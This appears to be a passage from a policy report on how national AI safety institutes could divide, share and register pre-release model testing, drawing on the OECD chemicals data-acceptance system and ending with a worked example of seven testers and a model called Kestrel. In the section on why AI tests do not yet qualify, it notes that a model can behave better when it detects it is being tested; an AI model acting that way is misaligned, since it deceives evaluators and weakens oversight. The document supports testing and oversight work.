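| Create a secretariat (*Safer together*; Adan and colleagues) | Britain coordinates, with no power over the others |
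| Let the biggest contributors lead, probably the United States and Britain (CSIS) | Overtaken; the United States sat out the third joint test and later asked developers to keep new models from Britain |
| Admit more countries, in tiers (Adan and colleagues) | Not adopted; still ten members |
| Accept one another's tests (*Safer together*) | Not adopted |
| Move European safety testing out of the EU AI Office (CFG) | Not adopted; the Commission gained its own power to test in August |

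The institutes have acted on the proposals about methods and meetings, but on hardly any about who tests what and who sees the results. The main proposals of 2026 are about how much power testers should have over developers.

### A lead institute for each danger

The simplest way to divide the work is to assign each danger to one institute. When a new model came out, one institute would test it for biological risks and another for hacking risks, and each would share its findings with the rest. *Safer together* argues that institutes would then compete less for the same few experts. An institute could also specialise in a task, such as responding to incidents.

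CSIS thought it "premature" to assign roles when most institutes were only months old. It preferred to let the experienced institutes do more while countries such as Kenya and Australia contributed in narrower ways. The institutes are older now, so that reason for waiting has weakened.

The Future Society warned that political shifts or diplomatic tensions could end the cooperation it proposed, suddenly leaving an institute without a critical test it relied on a partner to run. Britain's loss of access in September 2026 showed how quickly this can happen. Naming a deputy for each danger would help, but a deputy can take over at a week's notice only if it already runs the test regularly, which reduces the saving from dividing the work. Funding may also be a problem, since lead agencies in aid clusters that had no money set aside rarely filled the gaps they were responsible for.

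Other writers would divide the work by type of organisation. Adan and colleagues think institutes are well suited to tests that involve national security, because they combine technical skill with a connection to government. CFG wanted the EU AI Office to focus on enforcement and leave safety testing to a new scientific body, perhaps a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory. Developers might trust such a body more, but a regulator that runs no tests has to rely on others to assess what a model can do.

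### One basic test that everyone accepts

Under mutual recognition, one institute would run an agreed set of tests on a new model and the others would accept the results. *Safer together* says this would save resources and spare developers cost and bureaucracy. CSIS makes a similar argument about trade, noting that companies cannot easily prove a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. It also cites the American road safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and rates each out of five stars.

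The car agency serves one country. A closer precedent is the system under which dozens of countries accept one another's safety data on chemicals.

### How the chemicals system works

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide must show what it does to people and the environment. The tests for one new active ingredient cost about €21.5 million, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, and a government needs almost two person-years to review the results. If every country demanded its own tests, the company would pay repeatedly for much of the same work.

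In 1981 the members of the OECD made a binding agreement called Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's methods and rules of good laboratory practice, the other members have to accept the data. Each government still decides for itself whether the chemical is safe enough to sell.

Several arrangements make this work:

- **Common methods.** The OECD publishes detailed test guidelines and keeps revising them. Slankster-Schmierer (2025), in *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates*, counted 56 updates in one announcement.
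- **Inspected laboratories.** Each country has a programme that checks its laboratories. Every ten years, inspectors from other countries visit to evaluate the programme itself.
- **A way to complain.** The OECD encourages companies to report any country that rejects a valid study.
- **A trial period for newcomers.** A country outside the OECD must accept other countries' data first. It becomes a full participant only after OECD experts have evaluated its inspection programme on site. Seven countries have done this, including India and Brazil.

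The OECD estimated the savings in *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019).

| Item | € million a year |
|---|---|
| Pesticide tests not repeated | 206.9 |
| Tests of biocides, such as disinfectants, not repeated | 61.3 |
| Tests of new industrial chemicals not repeated | 44.7 |
| Tests of existing chemicals not repeated | 0.8 |
| Common formats for pesticide applications and reviews | 4.2 |
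| Cost of the programme | −8.4 |
| Net saving | 309.5 |

Almost 99% of the gross saving comes from avoiding repeat tests, and the rest from common paperwork. Aid donors who adopted a shared report form but kept their separate reports were addressing the smaller part of the problem.

The estimate has weaknesses. It comes from the OECD, which runs the programme and had to guess what would happen without it. The OECD assumed, based on surveys of companies, that a second country would otherwise reject 30% of the data on industrial chemicals and 35% of the data on new pesticides and biocides. The listed costs cover meetings, staff time and the secretariat, but apparently not the national inspectors. However, the OECD also left out the value of getting products to market sooner, which industry sources think could be about as large as the savings it counted. Even if the savings were half the estimate,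 about €150 million a year would remain after costs.

### Why AI tests do not yet qualify

Unlike a chemical, which is the same substance wherever it is tested, an AI model can behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and its developer may change it between testing and release.

The institutes have common methods for only part of their work, mainly automated benchmarks. Nobody inspects the institutes or the outside evaluators. An inspector who checked internet connections might have found the fault in Irregular's hacking tests months before Anthropic did. The institutes are also not bound to accept anything.

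The OECD took a long time to build the chemicals system, starting work in 1971, reaching the binding agreement in 1981 and adding the inspection rules in 1989. According to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*, about 1,000 new chemicals enter the market each year. Only a few dozen leading AI models do, so the chemicals system had more repetition to remove. For AI institutes, the main saving would be expert time in the few days before a release.

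Some AI tests come closer to meeting the conditions than others. Benchmark results for open-weight models are the easiest to accept, because every institute can download an identical copy of the model. The tester would share the prompts, answers and settings, and each government would draw its own conclusion about the risk.

A mistake in the one accepted test would mislead everyone who relied on it, but a second institute could look for marking errors by re-marking a small random sample of answers. Suppose it re-marks 100 answers from a 2,000-question test. If the first institute marked 10% of the answers wrongly, the second would almost certainly find an error. If the first marked 1% wrongly, the second would find at least one error about 64% of the time. Re-marking would not reveal poor questions.

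Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a system closer to laboratory inspection, in which the British institute would help set requirements for testing firms and the country's accreditation service would certify those that met them. This could improve the quality of testing in Britain. A certificate would save work in other countries only if they trusted the British inspectors. For this reason, inspectors in the chemicals system check one another's programmes.

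### One point of entry for developers

A developer could also send one notice, one set of documents and one contract to a common office, which would pass them on to the testers and book their time with the model. Both *Safer together* and Adan and colleagues called for the Network to have a secretariat, which could do this job.

The Future Society compared three kinds of secretariat. One that rotated among members, like the presidency of the G7, would share influence but lose experience at every handover. A permanent office in one country would be more stable, but other members might suspect the host of bias. An office inside the UN or the OECD would have more legitimacy and legal protection, but might be slow and make it harder to work with developers. Adan and colleagues suggested combining permanent seats for the most developed institutes with one to three rotating seats.

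If a common office were the only route to developers, whoever ran it could block testers. Had such an office existed in Washington in September 2026, the White House could have shut Britain out by instructing its own officials, without having to ask any company. The office should therefore forward requests but not approve them, and testers should stay free to deal with developers directly. Such an office would reduce paperwork but would not settle who tests first.

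### A register of planned and finished tests

A register would show which tests were planned, under way or finished for each version of a model. Before starting work, a tester could look up the model and choose to test for a danger that nobody else had covered.

Adan and colleagues list information that institutes can share at little risk, including their testing software, their plans and their definitions of an incident. They expect more reluctance to share a model's design or the techniques that bring out its abilities. They also favour sharing some results, partly because institutes without access to a model could then learn from those that have it. For sensitive exchanges, they point to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that helps national financial intelligence units exchange information securely.

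They acknowledge that developers may be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if more people will see the results, and that governments may refuse to share findings that touch on national security. A register could address much of this concern by recording that a test took place without necessarily disclosing its result.

| Information | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Danger tested, model version, tester, dates and status | Coordinator and all testers of the model | Public |
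| Method, score and uncertainty | Developer and the tester; other testers once every test of that danger is finished | All Network members, with a public summary |
| Details that would help an attacker | Developer and the few officials who must act | The same |
| Faults in the test itself, such as an open internet connection | All testers, on the same day | Public |

The first row contains no results, but it is enough to reveal most gaps. It should stay short, because the aid databases that worked best recorded a few facts that somebody needed for a decision. The second row keeps testers of the same danger from copying one another before they finish. Even rival governments may be able to share warnings like those in the last row. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mentions White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China.

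An entry for a planned test should expire unless the tester confirms by a set date that it has access to the model. Otherwise, a test that never happens could keep others from testing the same model, just as in Ukraine a payment that one charity had planned but not made could stop another from helping the same person.

American agencies might also refuse to list their tests. The register would then show gaps that did not exist, and another institute might repeat tests already done in secret. That would waste effort, but it is safer than wrongly believing that somebody has tested a model.

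### Repeating only the gravest tests

The risk of relying on a single partner is a reason to have two testers for some dangers. Testing for every danger twice would use up scarce staff and the developer's time, so governments could limit deliberate replication to the gravest dangers. For each of these, two teams would test every new model, using different methods and without seeing each other's results. The list could start with biology, cyber security and loss of control, three dangers that Amodei names.

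Any such list may be wrong. This one leaves out chemical weapons and any danger that nobody has thought of yet. Governments could revise it after each serious incident and reserve some testing time for unexpected dangers.

Evaluators would also need a rule for handling conflicting results. The cautious rule is to treat the worse result as correct until somebody explains the difference. Under this rule, adding a second independent tester can nearly double the chance of a false alarm, which is perhaps acceptable when the danger is a pandemic but not when it is a rude answer.

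### Leaving testers to compete

The alternative to this planning is to let testers choose their own work. Developers would invite the testers they preferred, and good testers would gain a reputation. In 2024, CFG saw some benefit in this, describing "positive competitive dynamics" as countries that wanted to shape the rules for AI set up institutes. With many testers, methods vary, and no single government can stop all the work by withdrawing one institute.

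The market for checking AI systems of every kind may also grow quickly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections of up to $276 billion worldwide by 2030. Singer and colleagues conclude in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that California will need to strengthen its network of evaluators and assessors.

But competition improves testing only if the customer wants a thorough test, and a developer with a launch date may prefer a quick and discreet one. A free market also doesn't require anyone to test for dangers that others have neglected, such as AI research in the case of GPT-6 Astra. Licences could exclude the weakest testers, but somebody would still have to pay for the neglected tests.

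### Amodei's plan for compulsory testing

All these arrangements depend on access to the model, which developers mostly give voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that American law require developers to give it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details.

Under the plan, a developer would assess the risks whenever it began training a leading model or using one internally. Government agencies "and/or third-party organizations they license" would then test the model. Other evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training, internal use or release through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The plan goes further than most testing arrangements so far, which have concentrated on models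 about to go on sale.

Amodei also wants a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that the period would last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days. The longer period would give outside testers several times the ten working days METR had with Mythos 5.1, if they could use the model during the wait.

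The words "and/or" leave the division of labour open. Agencies could do all the testing, or developers could choose among licensed firms, which would be a very different system. The five principles, as Stanton reports them, also give foreign institutes no role, so there could be another dispute over British access even if the United States made testing compulsory.

Critics question the motives behind the plan. David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls it regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's earlier essay by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei answers part of this criticism by agreeing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete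 solution". A single company that ignored voluntary promises could put everyone at risk.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Their agreement makes it less likely that the plan simply favours Anthropic, but the rules could still favour all three over newcomers. Much would depend on who wrote the licensing criteria and whether developers were allowed to choose and pay their own testers.

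Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

### A worked example with seven testers

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Kestrel in 40 days. Four institutes and three outside evaluators can test it. The institutes are North, in the developer's country, and South, East and West, which are abroad. The evaluators are Alder and Birch, which work in North's country, and Cedar, which works in South's.

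One plan combines several of the proposals. Under this plan, everyone accepts the results of one basic test. Two testers, one in the developer's country and one abroad, examine each of the three most serious dangers, and a single tester examines each of the others.

| Test | Tester in the developer's country | Tester abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | North | – |
| Biological weapons | Alder | South |
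| Hacking | North | South |
| Loss of control | Birch | Cedar |
| Chemical weapons | Alder | – |
| Safeguards in other languages | – | East |
| Harm to users in distress | – | West |
| Automating AI research | None yet | None yet |

The plan requires 11 tests. North, South and Alder each have enough staff for two, and the other four each have enough for one, so together they can run only 10.

On day 1 the developer sends one notice to the coordinator, with a code that identifies the exact version of Kestrel. By day 3 the testers have entered their plans in the register, and the coordinator sees that no one has signed up to test AI research. Birch has the skills but no free staff. The coordinator has until day 7 to find a tester and can draw on a reserve fund, so it pays Birch to bring in a second team.

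If Birch had refused, the coordinator would have told the developer and all four governments. A government with the power to block the release could have held Kestrel back until somebody ran the test. If no government had that power, the developer would still have decided whether to release Kestrel, but the public entry on release day would have read "no outside test".

On day 12, Birch finds that its supposedly sealed computers can reach the internet. It pauses its test and warns all the other testers that day, without mentioning any results.

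South and Alder submit their biology results on day 20. South found that Kestrel could guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a virus, while Alder found nothing dangerous. The developer and a few officials in the two countries receive the full account. The other testers see the methods and scores, but not the step itself. When South and Alder compare their records, they find that Alder missed the ability because it had tested a version of Kestrel with biological safeguards, which South's version lacked.

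The developer strengthens the safeguards, and Alder tests the final version on day 35. After the release, the public can read that two bodies tested Kestrel for biological dangers, that one found a problem, and that Alder checked the fix.

If North's government tells the developer on day 4 to keep Kestrel from everyone abroad, South, East, West and Cedar lose five tests in total. Alder, North and Birch still cover the three gravest dangers, but with one tester per danger instead of two. If each tester has a 0.6 chance of catching a flaw and they work independently, the chance of catching it falls from 0.84 to 0.6. If the group had named a single lead for each danger, with South responsible for biology and Cedar for loss of control, nobody would have been left to test for either.

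The coordinator could use the reserve to pay Alder or Birch for the tests that East and West had planned, if either could find the staff and language skills, but it could not make North's government lift the order. South's officials would know from the register which tests were still going ahead, but they would learn the results only if the developer and North's government allowed it.
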